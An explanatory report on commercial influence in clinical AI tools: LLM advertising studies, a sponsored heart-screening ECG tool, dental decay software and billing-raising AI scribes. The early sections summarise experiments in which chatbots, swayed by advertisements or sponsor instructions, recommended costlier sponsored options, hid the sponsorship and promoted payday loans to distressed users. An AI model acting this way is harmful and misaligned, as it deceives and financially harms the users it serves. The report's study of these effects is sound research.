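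The models' explanations gave readers little warning of the advertisement's influence. Only 29.9% of free-text responses mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the models' stated confidence did not change. Free-text answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in other answers.

Comparing a case alone with the same case plus an advertisement can't separate the effect of promotion from the effect of mentioning a drug. A neutral paragraph about dapagliflozin might also have made a model more likely to choose it. The distinction matters little to a patient, but it affects the remedy. If any mention of a drug is enough to change the model's choice, removing promotional language from the advertisement won't help, and the vendor has to keep the whole text away from the model.

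### Instructions to favour a sponsor

A vendor can also tell its model to favour a sponsor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to the model, encouraged but did not require the model to favour certain airlines. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model chose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the result.

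Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The average rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. When a user had already asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, GPT-5.1 often brought up the sponsored one anyway, and it did not disclose the sponsorship in 89% of those recommendations. Claude 4.5 Opus did not disclose it in 98% of its own, despite its low rate on the first test.

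*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. GPT-4o recommended it 45% of the time, well below the 71% implied by the original results, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

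The reproduction also showed how easily errors can distort these measurements. Both teams used a second language model to classify the answers. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, this model's output was cut off before it gave a classification, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations fell to 4.7%. Another error produced a sponsorship concealment rate of 3%, whereas the original paper had found about 96%. A vendor that made either mistake in its own testing could report in good faith that its product had almost no problem.

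Maier and colleagues then tried a remedy that needs no help from the vendor, in which the user asks for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. This request, about two dozen words long, cut sponsored recommendations to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. It probably works so well because the flights differed mainly in price, which is easy to compare in a table. Drugs differ in benefits, side effects, interactions and cost, and the evidence on each may be uncertain. A table would still help a clinician see what the answer had left out, but the clinician would have to think to ask for it, and the model would choose the rows.

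Mount Sinai's drug advertisements did not clearly push models towards bad treatments. But when Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, who make short-term loans at very high interest, the two OpenAI models did so for a user in financial distress in 200 of 200 trials, and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. (A keyword search counted these promotions, and a manual check suggested that it rarely overcounted.) The studies used different models, but they also used different kinds of text. The drug advertisement only described a product, whereas the lending prompt contained an order from the company running the assistant. A vendor that decides to favour a sponsor can therefore probably do more harm than an advertiser whose text the model only reads.

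Results from one test also don't predict results from another. Gemini 3 Pro was among the models less inclined to recommend the sponsored flight, while the Gemini models in the drug study were the most easily swayed by an advertisement. A hospital therefore can't rely on a developer's general reputation. It would have to test the product it is buying with the kind of commercial text that product might contain.

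### What models recommend without a sponsor

AI models can favour brand-name drugs even when no one has paid them to. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five models favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. The models' choices often differed from what doctors prescribe, and in a simulation they raised spending substantially. The preference probably comes from the large amount of online text about well-known brands. A tool that favours an advertiser's brand may therefore have learned to do so in training, and an auditor would need to test it without the advertisement before attributing the preference to the payment.

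Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, recorded this kind of baseline for mental health. They gave 41 models 19 cases, such as moderate depression and chronic insomnia. Each case had three versions, in which a clinician described a patient, a caregiver described a relative, or a person described themselves. For each version, they asked one open question and four about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. They asked each question three times, which produced 35,055 responses in total. The audit used no system prompt and had no sponsor, so it did not directly test the effect of advertising.

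Twenty-nine of the models also rated long lists of treatments for the same cases, and they mostly recommended treatments they had rated well. But when the question was about one type of treatment, their first choice was more often something they had rated below zero, usually with conditions attached. The question was only whether the model would recommend any medications, so it could have answered "no". This suggests that an advertisement could also change the answer without any commercial text reaching the model, by leading a clinician to ask about drugs instead of what to do for the patient.

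Flathers and colleagues set no standard of correct treatment, so their audit can't show which recommendations were wrong. It is useful for detecting commercial influence because it provides a dated record of the models' answers. Only five of the 41 models had a fixed version, and developers could update some of the others without notice. If a model later began to favour a product, comparing its new answers with the saved ones would reveal the change but not its cause.

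### Whether the results apply to clinical products

None of this shows that OpenEvidence's answers favour its advertisers. In the drug and flight experiments, the researchers put commercial text into the model's input, and no named clinical product is known to work that way. The Mount Sinai team tested general chatbots and left out specialised medical tools.

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes generative advertisements, which are AI responses that depend on both the user's question and sponsored information, from advertisements that leave the main output unchanged. OpenEvidence describes its advertisements as the second kind. If that description is accurate, the 12.6-point rise at Mount Sinai indicates what could happen if the separation between advertisements and answers failed, for example because a model read a web page or record screen that had an advertisement on it, but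 it is not an estimate of the bias in OpenEvidence's answers.

Sponsorship could also affect which sources a tool uses. *Advertising in AI systems* warns that commercial influence may lead a system to feature some publishers' information over others'. In medicine, a vendor might do this while citing only real sources, by searching a sponsor's educational pages along with journals or by ranking a licensed source above a better one.

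Clinicians still see advertisements that are kept separate from the answer, but the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. Ordinary search placement made people hardly more likely to choose a sponsored book than they would have been by chance, whereas a chatbot that tried to persuade them changed many more choices. Keeping advertisements separate from answers may therefore prevent most of their effect. However, drug makers keep buying the space, and they can show a doctor the same drug many times over months, which the experiment's single shopping session did not test.

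Mount Sinai's researchers recommend running a system with and without promotional content to see whether its recommendations change. OpenEvidence could do this by asking its system the same questions with advertising on and off, and letting outsiders examine the answers. If the answers differed only by the random variation normal for language models, that would be some evidence for the company's assurance.

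### Arguments for and against advertising

The best argument for advertising is that it can pay for free answers with references for clinicians who lack a hospital subscription, as some in small practices may. Without such a tool, they might use a general web search, which also carries advertisements. When an advertisement is visibly labeled, readers can see who is paying, which they could not do with Practice Fusion's alert. An advertisement can contain news that a doctor needs, such as a new treatment for a rare disease.

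The first objection to drug advertising in clinical answer tools is that it can reach clinicians just before they make a decision, because a question about heart failure, for example, reveals what they are deciding. Medical journals have faced a slower version of this problem, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises against placing advertisements next to articles on the same subject. Answer tools that match advertisements to questions are designed to create such pairings.

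Advertising can also affect which subjects get attention, even if every answer is honest. The maker of a new cancer drug has a large marketing budget, while old generics and physiotherapy usually have no such backer. A company funded by advertising therefore has a reason to improve its product first in the specialties that advertisers want. Newspapers are less likely to mention a drug's side effects when its maker advertises with them, which shows how advertising pressure can also affect content. An answer tool with a fixed process for finding evidence may resist this pressure better than a newsroom, but its managers still decide which sources and topics to invest in.

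Patients using general chatbots have less knowledge than doctors to check an answer against. *Advertising and large language models* points out that patients may use these tools to choose a clinician as well as a treatment, so the advertiser could be a clinic. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and said at the time that it would keep them away from conversations about health.

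### Evidence on prescribing

Omar and colleagues measured what models recommended, not what doctors prescribed or patients took. The best estimate of a sponsored tool's effect in real use is still the small effect that Li and Zhou found for the Practice Fusion alert. That alert appeared within the clinical workflow, and its sponsor had helped design it, so an advertisement beside an answer might well have a smaller effect.

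*Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost*, a 2010 systematic review of drug promotion in general, found no net improvement in prescribing among doctors who received information from drug makers. It found some evidence of higher costs and lower quality, but the studies were too limited for a firm conclusion about how promotion affects prescribing, and none examined patients' health. The review is mainly evidence against the argument that promotion educates doctors, and it gives no reliable estimate of the harm.

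Chatbot advice can affect a consultation even without a sponsor. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that used medical records to follow patients after they talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was cautious about medicines and encouraged diagnostic tests, and the paper reports changes in how doctors managed these patients, along with less follow-up care. It attributes the slant to design choices because models from different developers differed so much, but differences in training data could produce the same pattern without anyone having chosen it. A commercial slant is more worrying because a chatbot's advice can reach the doctor through the patient.

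The missing study is one in which a company withholds a drug's advertisements from a random group of clinicians and compares their prescriptions with those of clinicians who were shown the advertisements. Sellers of EHR messages already compare doctors who saw a campaign with doctors who didn't, to show drug makers a return on their money. The sellers use these comparisons as sales material and count extra prescriptions as success whether or not the patients needed them.

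### Which promotion rules apply

In the US, the FDA regulates prescription drug advertising. Public Citizen's *Citizen Petition to Ban Direct-To-Consumer (DTC) Advertising of Human Prescription Drugs* cites the two main provisions, section 502(n) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the regulation at 21 C.F.R. § 202.1. Under them, an advertisement must summarise the drug's side effects, the reasons not to use it and its effectiveness, must not mislead, and must present risks and benefits in fair balance. Drug makers send promotional material to the FDA when they first use it but generally don't need prior approval. These rules cover advertisements to doctors as well as patients. Public Citizen's proposed ban would cover only advertising to consumers, so it would not affect OpenEvidence or EHR messages.

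A short banner may fall under an exception for reminder advertisements, which name a drug without saying what it treats and don't have to list its risks. But if a targeted banner names a drug just after a doctor has asked about heart failure, its placement arguably indicates what the drug treats. The exception doesn't cover drugs with the FDA's most serious kind of warning, such as extended-release opioids.

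Other countries restrict drug advertising by audience. In the UK, for example, companies may promote prescription medicines to health professionals but not to the public. A tool that verifies its users are clinicians can therefore sell drug advertising that a public chatbot can't.

Two further US laws apply to the payment and the disclosure. The Anti-Kickback Statute, the basis of the Practice Fusion prosecution, can apply even to a payment labeled as advertising in the contract. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, which Wu and colleagues note include presenting a ranking as objective when payment determined the order. A developer that let sponsors influence its tool's answers without disclosing it could violate both laws.

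The drug-advertising rules fit least well where an advertisement changes an answer that the drug company did not write. The rules apply to makers, packers and distributors of drugs. A maker that had only bought space on the screen could say that the recommendation was not its advertisement, and the vendor could say that it had never told the model to favour the drug, both of which would have been true in the Mount Sinai experiment.

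## Detection software that can lead to unneeded treatment: heart screening and dental X-rays

A drug maker can also pay for software that finds patients who may need its drug. Viz.ai, whose stroke software Medicare agreed to pay for, sells such a tool for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), an inherited disease that thickens the heart muscle. People with HCM may have no symptoms for years, but the disease can obstruct blood flow and is a leading cause of sudden cardiac death in the young. Viz HCM analyses routine electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and alerts a cardiologist when one shows possible signs of HCM. The cardiologist decides whether to order an ultrasound or MRI scan to confirm the disease.

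### The agreement with Bristol Myers Squibb

In March 2023, the press release *Viz.ai Announces Agreement with Bristol Myers Squibb to Enable Earlier Detection* announced a multi-year deal to deploy Viz.ai's tool for detecting hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. A Bristol Myers Squibb executive described the deal as support for Viz.ai's research and development. The FDA authorized the tool that August, and *Viz.ai Receives First De Novo Approval by the FDA for Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* confirmed that the deal was also paying for the tool's deployment. The companies did not disclose the amount, according to Fierce Biotech's *Viz.ai secures Bristol Myers Squibb's backing for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy-spotting AI*.

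Bristol Myers Squibb sells mavacamten, which went on sale in 2022 at a list price of about $89,500 a year. Mavacamten was the only approved drug in its class when the companies signed, so Bristol Myers Squibb could gain from new diagnoses even if no alert named the drug. Purdue was in a similar position with extended-release opioids.

Viz.ai has been open about this reasoning. Steve Sweeny, its head of business development, said in an interview with L.E.K. Consulting that undiagnosed HCM was a problem for patients, providers and a sponsor with a drug for the disease. He described the company's projects as helping to "grow the market for life science clients". The company's sales page for drug and device makers, *AI-Powered Care Accelerator*, offers them an increase in "the number of treatable patients". By January 2026 Viz.ai had 13 such partners and had doubled its business with them in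 18 months, according to *Viz.ai Closes 2025 with Record Scale and Patient Impact*. It has since signed a similar deal with Alnylam covering another heart disease, for which Alnylam sells a drug.

The main differences from Practice Fusion's arrangement are that the sponsor's name is public, the alert suggests a disease rather than a treatment, and a cardiologist has to confirm the diagnosis. No public evidence suggests that Bristol Myers Squibb chose the alert threshold or wrote the message.

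### How many flagged patients have the disease

The FDA based its decision on ECGs from 3,196 patients at three Massachusetts hospitals, 291 of whom had HCM. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, the tool flagged 199 of the 291, a sensitivity of 68.4%. It also flagged 25 of the 2,905 patients without HCM, so its specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly did not flag) was 99.1%.

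In that group 89% of flagged patients had HCM, but only because the researchers had included so many people with the disease. Roughly one person in 500 has it in the general population, and the FDA estimated that at that rate 13.7% of flagged patients would have HCM. The agency accepted this because HCM is hard to diagnose and the follow-up tests carry little risk.

Cleveland Clinic began running the tool on all adult ECGs at its main campus in February 2024. Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* reports that the tool flagged 1,265 of 45,873 patients over eight and a half months. Doctors already knew that 511 of them had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM). Another 63 were newly diagnosed with HCM, and 691 turned out to have something else, such as high blood pressure or a narrowed heart valve. That is one new diagnosis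 for every 728 people tested, and about 11 false alarms for each new diagnosis.

In *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram*, Park, Kermanshahchi and colleagues (2026) checked the tool against MRI at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. It flagged 87 of 150 patients with HCM and none of 83 without it. But the researchers had chosen the 83 because their scans showed no heart muscle disease, which left out the patients most likely to cause false alarms. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* lists several conditions that resemble HCM, including heart muscle thickening from high blood pressure and enlarged hearts in athletes.

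The PPV of this one tool therefore ranges from 8% to 100%, depending on whom the researchers tested and counted.

| Patients | Flagged | With HCM | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedars-Sinai, with no look-alike diseases among the controls | 87 | 87 | 100% |
| Massachusetts test group, where 1 in 11 had HCM | 224 | 199 | 89% |
| Cleveland, everyone flagged | 1,265 | 574 | 45% |
| Estimate per 100,000 people if 1 in 500 has HCM | 996 | 137 | 14% |
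| Cleveland, leaving out patients already diagnosed | 754 | 63 | 8% |

The last row matters most to a hospital that wants to find new patients. Viz.ai's summary, *Four New Studies Demonstrate that Viz.ai Finds New Patients with Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, instead reports that the tool identified 574 HCM patients in Cleveland, without mentioning that doctors already knew about 511 of them. It describes the 691 false alarms as patients with "an alternate clinically relevant diagnosis". Both statements are accurate, but they make the tool look more useful than it was.

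A vague alert also makes it harder for doctors to judge how much follow-up a patient needs. In *Calibration of ECG-Based Deep-Learning Algorithm Scores for Patients Flagged as High Risk*, Lampert (2025) warns that the raw scores may have a low positive predictive value. The team converted them into probabilities, so a doctor can tell one patient that the chance of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is about 60% and another that it is much lower. Viz.ai sponsored this work and pays Lampert as a consultant, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Algorithm Can Help Identify High-Risk Heart Patients* (2025). A vendor's money can therefore also pay for research that clarifies its product's weaknesses.

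### Where the alert threshold ended up

At a cut-off of 0.95, the tool flagged only half of Cleveland's HCM patients and had a specificity of 99.6%, which implies about 180 false alarms. Lowering the cut-off to 0.85 brought in all 574 known and new patients but raised the false alarms to 691. (The resulting sensitivity of 100% is a product of the study's design, since nobody looked for HCM among people below the cut-off.)

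A company selling an HCM drug has a reason to prefer the lower cut-off. The available evidence suggests that Viz.ai did not tune the tool that way. Park and colleagues, three of whom work for the company, describe a threshold set to keep false alarms rare. Viz.ai sponsored a study across five health systems in which researchers changed the threshold partway through and nearly halved the share of ECGs flagged. EMJ's *AI-Enabled ECG Helps Identify Undiagnosed Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* reports that the alerts clinicians reviewed were just as likely as before to lead to a patient's enrolment. A vendor also has a reason to limit alerts, because doctors ignore tools that interrupt them too often. Even in this study, clinicians reviewed just under 70% of the alerts.

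The five systems screened 145,848 ECGs, enrolled 217 patients and confirmed 17 new cases among them, or about one per 8,600 ECGs screened. The yield in Cleveland was much higher, probably because it is a referral centre for heart disease and because follow-up differed.

### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have caused the patient trouble. The patient gains nothing from the diagnosis but may still have treatment, further scans and years of worry, whereas a false alarm usually ends with a normal scan.

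Suppose 100,000 people have an ECG, and 200 of them have HCM. With the accuracy that the FDA reported, the tool flags 137 of the 200 and 859 people without the disease. Scans rule out HCM in the 859, and doctors diagnose the 137. Suppose also that 50 of the 137 would have lived a normal life without learning of the disease. This number is invented for the example, because nobody knows the real one. Doctors can't tell which 50 they are, so they may treat all 137. If they do, and treatment causes a serious side effect in 4% of patients, about two of the 50 will have one without benefiting from treatment.

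Accuracy studies can't detect this problem, because all 50 count as correct results and raise the tool's sensitivity and PPV. A lower threshold would probably add milder cases, so the share of overdiagnosed patients could grow even if doctors confirmed every diagnosis.

Survival figures can also mislead. A woman who learns at 63 that she has HCM and dies at 75 has survived 12 years after diagnosis. If a tool had found the disease at 60 and she had still died at 75, that figure would have been 15 years, even though she lived no longer. A fair test has to compare everyone who was offered screening with similar people who were not. FindATrial's *VIZ ACCESS HCM multi-site registry of patients with ECG alerts* describes Viz.ai's registry of about 500 flagged patients, which has no such comparison group because everyone in it had an alert.

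Researchers at Mount Sinai proposed in 2026 that patients with an alert but no visible disease should count as "pre-positive" and have another ultrasound within one to three years, since some later develop HCM. This could catch dangerous disease early, but it would also turn many people whose scans were clear into long-term patients.

### What earlier diagnosis could gain

Doctors have found only an estimated 10% to 20% of HCM cases, according to MedPath's *Viz HCM (ECG Assist) Utilization Workflow Pilot*. Diagnosis can lead to treatment that prevents sudden death, and it can warn relatives who may have inherited the disease. Park and colleagues looked back at 28 patients whom the tool would have flagged at least a year before their MRI. Nine had no diagnosis at the time of the first flag, and the tool would have given them a median head start of 2.6 years. Four of the nine later had scans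 that showed a high risk of sudden death. In *Advanced Diagnosis of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy with AI-ECG*, one patient's ECG pointed to HCM more than 16 years before the diagnosis.

These patients were all eventually diagnosed, so they can't show how many people with undetected HCM would have stayed well. The case for screening a large undiagnosed group depends on many of its members being at risk. If most are not, screening could lead to overdiagnosis.

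The drug maker also stands to gain from only some of the diagnoses, because mavacamten is for obstructive HCM, in which the thickened muscle blocks blood leaving the heart. A large trial found no clinical benefit in the nonobstructive form, and Viz HCM detects both forms equally well. Of the Cedars-Sinai patients with HCM, 11% were taking a drug in mavacamten's class. If the same share of Cleveland's 63 new patients took the drug, that would be about seven people, worth roughly $600,000 a year at the launch price. The share in Cleveland could well be higher, since many Cedars-Sinai patients had their scans before the drug existed.

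Cleveland Clinic describes one patient who began mavacamten after an AI-assisted diagnosis and responded very well. The drug can cause heart failure, so patients need regular ultrasound checks while they take it. For Viz HCM, the commercial stake is documented, but no one has documented harm to patients or shown that they live longer or feel better because a hospital uses the tool.

### Dental X-ray software

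In dentistry the buyer's stake is more direct, because a dentist who finds decay usually also sells the filling. Overjet and Pearl, two US vendors, make software that marks suspected decay on X-rays in colour. They market it to dental chains partly by promising that more patients will accept the proposed treatment once they can see the problem, which raises revenue. Chains can also buy reports that compare what the software detected with what their dentists diagnosed. They can use these reports to find neglected disease, but also to set sales targets. Overjet also sells to dental insurers, which use its analysis to check whether the treatment they are asked to pay for was necessary.

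A higher acceptance rate may mean that more patients are agreeing to fillings they need, or that a coloured outline on the X-ray is persuading them to accept fillings they don't need. Separating the two would require an independent check of the X-rays and, ideally, several years of follow-up on teeth that dentists left untreated.

Sarah Mertens and colleagues at Charité, a university hospital in Berlin, published the best-known randomized trial in 2021. Each of 22 dentists examined 20 bitewing X-rays, which show the back teeth, and used the program dentalXrai Pro on ten of them, according to Dental Tribune's *Study highlights how artificial intelligence can be used for detection of caries*. The dentists found more decay with the software, without many more false alarms. DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries* reports that the improvement was limited to decay in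 the enamel, the tooth's outer layer.

The dentists also chose invasive treatment more often when they used the software. This is a concern because fluoride and better cleaning can stop or reverse enamel decay, whereas drilling permanently removes part of the tooth. Mertens and colleagues warned of overtreatment and suggested pairing detection with advice on how to treat lesions of different depths. In a later economic analysis, the Berlin group found that the software was no more cost-effective than ordinary detection, because more invasive treatment offset the gain in accuracy.

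One of the researchers, Falk Schwendicke, had co-founded the dentalXrai project, which became a company. This interest makes the warning about overtreatment more credible, though it would normally be a reason to doubt favourable results. Dentists in the trial worked only from X-rays and earned no fee for fillings, so payment did not cause their shift towards invasive treatment. Dentists who earn more from fillings might shift further, but examining the tooth and talking to the patient might make them more cautious.

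Other studies find a similar trade-off in accuracy. *The ADEPT study* (Devlin, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested AssistDent, a program from Manchester Imaging. Two of the researchers were directors of the company. The review *Artificial Intelligence Integrated with Intraoral Digital Imaging in Dental Caries Detection* reports that, for enamel decay, sensitivity rose from 44.3% to 75.8% with the software, while specificity fell from 96.3% to 85.4%. This means that dentists using the software wrongly marked 14.6% of sound surfaces, about four times the 3.7% wrongly marked without it.

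Dentists miss a lot of decay without help. *Performance evaluation of AI-based caries detection technology and its educational training module* cites a review of 117 studies in which dentists found, on average, only 24% of the decay between teeth that X-rays can reveal. Finding more of it early would help patients if dentists responded with fluoride and monitoring.

Newer trials have begun to measure that response. Pul, Tichy and colleagues, including Schwendicke, studied treatment decisions as well as accuracy in a randomized trial on signs of disease at the root tip. A Dutch trial with 25 dentists, due to finish in June 2026, mainly studies treatment recommendations. Its BiotechHunter entry, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Dentists' Decision-Making Process During Caries Detection*, notes that research on this question is scarce. As with Viz HCM, the financial incentive to treat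 is clear, but the trials have not shown that real patients lost healthy tooth to unneeded fillings because of the software.

### An experiment in which AI reduced overtreatment

AI advice can also counter a financial incentive to treat. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, Wang, Wei and Xue (2024) gave 120 medical students in Wuhan, China, 20 written cases each. Each case had five possible drugs, only one of them correct. Students could prescribe one or two drugs, and the researchers counted any choice of two as overtreatment. A third of the students earned a flat fee per case, a third earned twice as much for two drugs as for one, and a third earned most for choosing only the correct drug. Their choices also determined a donation to children with cancer, which stood in for the patient's health. After giving a first answer, each student read a recommendation from ChatGPT and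 could change the prescription.

| Pay scheme | Two drugs chosen, before AI advice | Two drugs chosen, after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| More pay for two drugs | 58.1% | 42.9% |
| Most pay for the one correct drug | 26.0% | 9.8% |

The AI's advice reduced overtreatment even among students who lost money by following it, but money had the larger effect. Under the two schemes that did not reward extra drugs, students chose two drugs about 25% of the time, presumably because they were unsure. The rate was 33 percentage points higher among students who earned more for two drugs, and Wang and colleagues attribute that difference, which is 57% of the overtreatment in that group, to money. Even after the AI's advice, students paid for extra drugs chose two far more often than students on a flat fee had without it.

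The experiment probably overstates the effect of the advice, because every student answered twice and some would surely have dropped a second drug without AI, but no group reconsidered without it. The definition of overtreatment is also stricter than it looks, because under the donation rules a second drug helped the patient on average whenever it had more than a one-in-three chance of being the right one. Before the advice, patients did about as well when students were paid for extra drugs as when they were paid a flat fee, with average donations of 4.87 and 4.89 yuan. The extra prescriptions included more correct drugs, which made up for the wrong ones. When the researchers recalculated the results assuming wrong drugs did more harm, patients did clearly worse when students were paid for extra drugs.

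In this experiment, only the prescriber had a financial stake in the choice, and ChatGPT always recommended a single drug. The result therefore supports giving independent advice to doctors whose pay rewards treatment. It doesn't show how the students would have responded to a tool whose vendor also profited from the second drug.

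## AI scribes and coding software that raise hospital and clinic bills

Decision support can also bring in money without changing a patient's care, by changing how clinicians record and bill for it. An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the clinical note. Coding software reads notes, test results and other records, and suggests the diagnosis and billing codes for the insurance claim. US clinics and hospitals usually earn more when the record shows a sicker patient or a harder decision, so a tool that captures more detail can pay for itself.

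Saving time is another reason for doctors to want a scribe. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a short review by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a study in which clinicians spent 20% less time on documentation, or about two minutes less per appointment.

### From conversation to bill

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes how this works with Abridge, a widely used scribe. The doctor records the visit on a phone or laptop, and speech recognition software transcribes the recording. A second system uses the transcript, notes from earlier visits and diagnoses already in the record to draft a note with the patient's history, the examination and the plan. The doctor can check the draft against the transcript, edit it and sign it. In the hospital network studied, doctors kept fewer than a third of the drafts, but they left 80%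 to 90% of the text in those drafts unchanged.

Some scribes also fill in orders, diagnosis codes and billing codes from the transcript, according to a market scan by ASPE, the US health department's policy office. Otherwise, a human coder chooses the codes after the doctor signs the note, often from a list that software suggests. Newer products may assign the codes without a human coder.

The main billing code for a clinic visit runs from 99202 to 99205 for a new patient and from 99211 to 99215 for a returning one, and the last digit is the level. A doctor can justify the level by either the total time spent or the complexity of the decisions. Complexity depends on the problems the doctor addressed, the data they reviewed and the risk of the treatment, and at least two of these three must meet the level billed.

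Suppose a returning patient has stable high blood pressure, and the doctor renews her tablets. They also discuss her COPD, a chronic lung disease. The doctor finds it stable and tells her to keep using her inhaler. A busy doctor who writes the note that evening may forget to mention the COPD, but an AI scribe will probably include it.

| | Note written from memory | Note drafted from the recording |
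|---|---|---|
| Problems in the note | High blood pressure | High blood pressure and COPD |
| Complexity of the problems | Low (one stable chronic illness) | Moderate (two stable chronic illnesses) |
| Risk of treatment | Moderate (prescription drugs) | Moderate (prescription drugs) |
| Code | 99213 | 99214 |
| Medicare's 2026 payment for the doctor's work | 1.30 units × $33.40 = $43 | 1.92 units × $33.40 = $64 |
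| Full 2026 payment in a doctor's office, including overheads | Roughly $95 | Roughly $135 |

The units are relative value units (RVUs), Medicare's measure of the work and expense a service involves. The patient usually pays 20% of the total, so her share rises by about $8.

The higher bill is correct here because the doctor did assess the COPD. If the doctor and patient had never discussed it and the scribe had taken it from an earlier note, the same claim would be upcoding, which means billing for a more serious diagnosis or a more complex service than the facts support. Researchers who have only claims can't distinguish the two cases, so they measure how severe or complex the billed codes are for a given group of patients. This measure, called coding intensity, can rise with or without upcoding.

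For a hospital stay, by contrast, the insurer usually makes a single payment based on the stay's diagnosis-related group. Many groups have a higher-paying tier for patients with complications or other illnesses, and one secondary diagnosis can be enough to qualify a stay for it. Some of these diagnoses are based on a single laboratory value, such as low hemoglobin after a birth, and software can search every chart for those values.

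### The vendor's stake

A scribe vendor that charges a subscription gets no share of the higher bills, but it needs the customer to renew. At Riverside Health, a Virginia hospital system that uses Abridge, level-4 visits rose by 4 percentage points and level-5 visits by 1 point among returning patients. Its chief medical information officer, Charles Frazier, said in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* that this "more than pays" for the software. He attributes the rise to more complete notes, giving the example of COPD that would otherwise be forgotten.

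Vendors now advertise such gains. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), a brief for insurers, collects their claims. Ambience, which makes a scribe, advertises an extra $13,000 per clinician per year. SmarterDx, which searches hospital charts for missed diagnoses before the bill goes out, advertises a return of five to one. *AI's unintended consequences* (Axios, 2026) describes a case study in which Suki, another scribe, raised revenue by up to $1,000 per provider per month. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports a similar gain of $1,004 a month at one health system.

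Increases of this size can occur without fraud. If one in ten of a doctor's 3,000 annual visits is billed one level higher, as in the COPD example, Medicare would pay about $12,000 more a year. But the claims come from vendors and satisfied customers, and a before-and-after figure from a single customer can't separate the software's effect from other changes.

Competition may push vendors to put more emphasis on revenue. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, note that Doximity gives its scribe to doctors for free, which suggests that basic transcription is becoming a commodity. Vendors then have to compete on what their products do after transcription, including how well the note supports a higher billing code. Some customers also own part of their vendor. Cedars-Sinai has invested in the coding software company Fathom, and Mass General Brigham and Yale Medicine have invested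 in CodaMetrix, which also makes coding software.

The developer of a coding tool has to decide how much evidence justifies suggesting a diagnosis, which is like setting an alert threshold. With a lower threshold, the tool suggests more illnesses that doctors forgot to record, but also more that the patient doesn't have. The hospital earns money from both until someone audits it. A tool that was as good at deleting unsupported diagnoses as at adding missing ones would make bills more accurate, but it would be harder to sell as a way to increase revenue.

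### What studies of clinic visits found

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* used insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were adopting scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits coded at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, reaching 80% at one system. For returning patients, it rose by 7 to 12 points.

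Trilliant had no comparison group, and much of the period came before scribes were common. Its earlier work suggests that part of the rise would have happened anyway. Across physician offices, code 99214 went from 38.5% of visits in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. The six systems adopted scribes at different times, but Trilliant did not test whether each system's codes rose when it adopted a scribe.

Two studies from 2026 used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in billing among doctors who got an AI scribe with the change over the same period among doctors who did not.

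*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 physicians and 1.2 million visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) from January 2023 to April 2025. The 698 physicians who adopted a scribe billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit and 1.81 more per week than they otherwise would have, and had 0.80 more visits a week. Insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. At 2025 Medicare rates, the weekly gain is worth $3,044 a year per physician, less than a quarter of what Ambience advertises. The gain per visit is worth only about $1.30, roughly what would result if one visit in 30 were billed one level higher.

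Private insurers generally pay more than Medicare, so actual revenue may have been higher. Physicians chose whether to use the scribe, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't in ways the study couldn't adjust for. Holmgren and colleagues also say they can't distinguish upcoding from more services or more accurate coding.

Aslim and colleagues studied 1,868 physicians in a network that gave them access to Abridge at different times, without telling them the date in advance. This makes it less likely that keen adopters explain the result. Access led to five or six more visits per physician per month, and about three more visits at level 4 or 5. Total work RVUs rose by about 35 a month from an average of 226.8. (The paper calls this 21%, but 35 is 15% of 226.8.)

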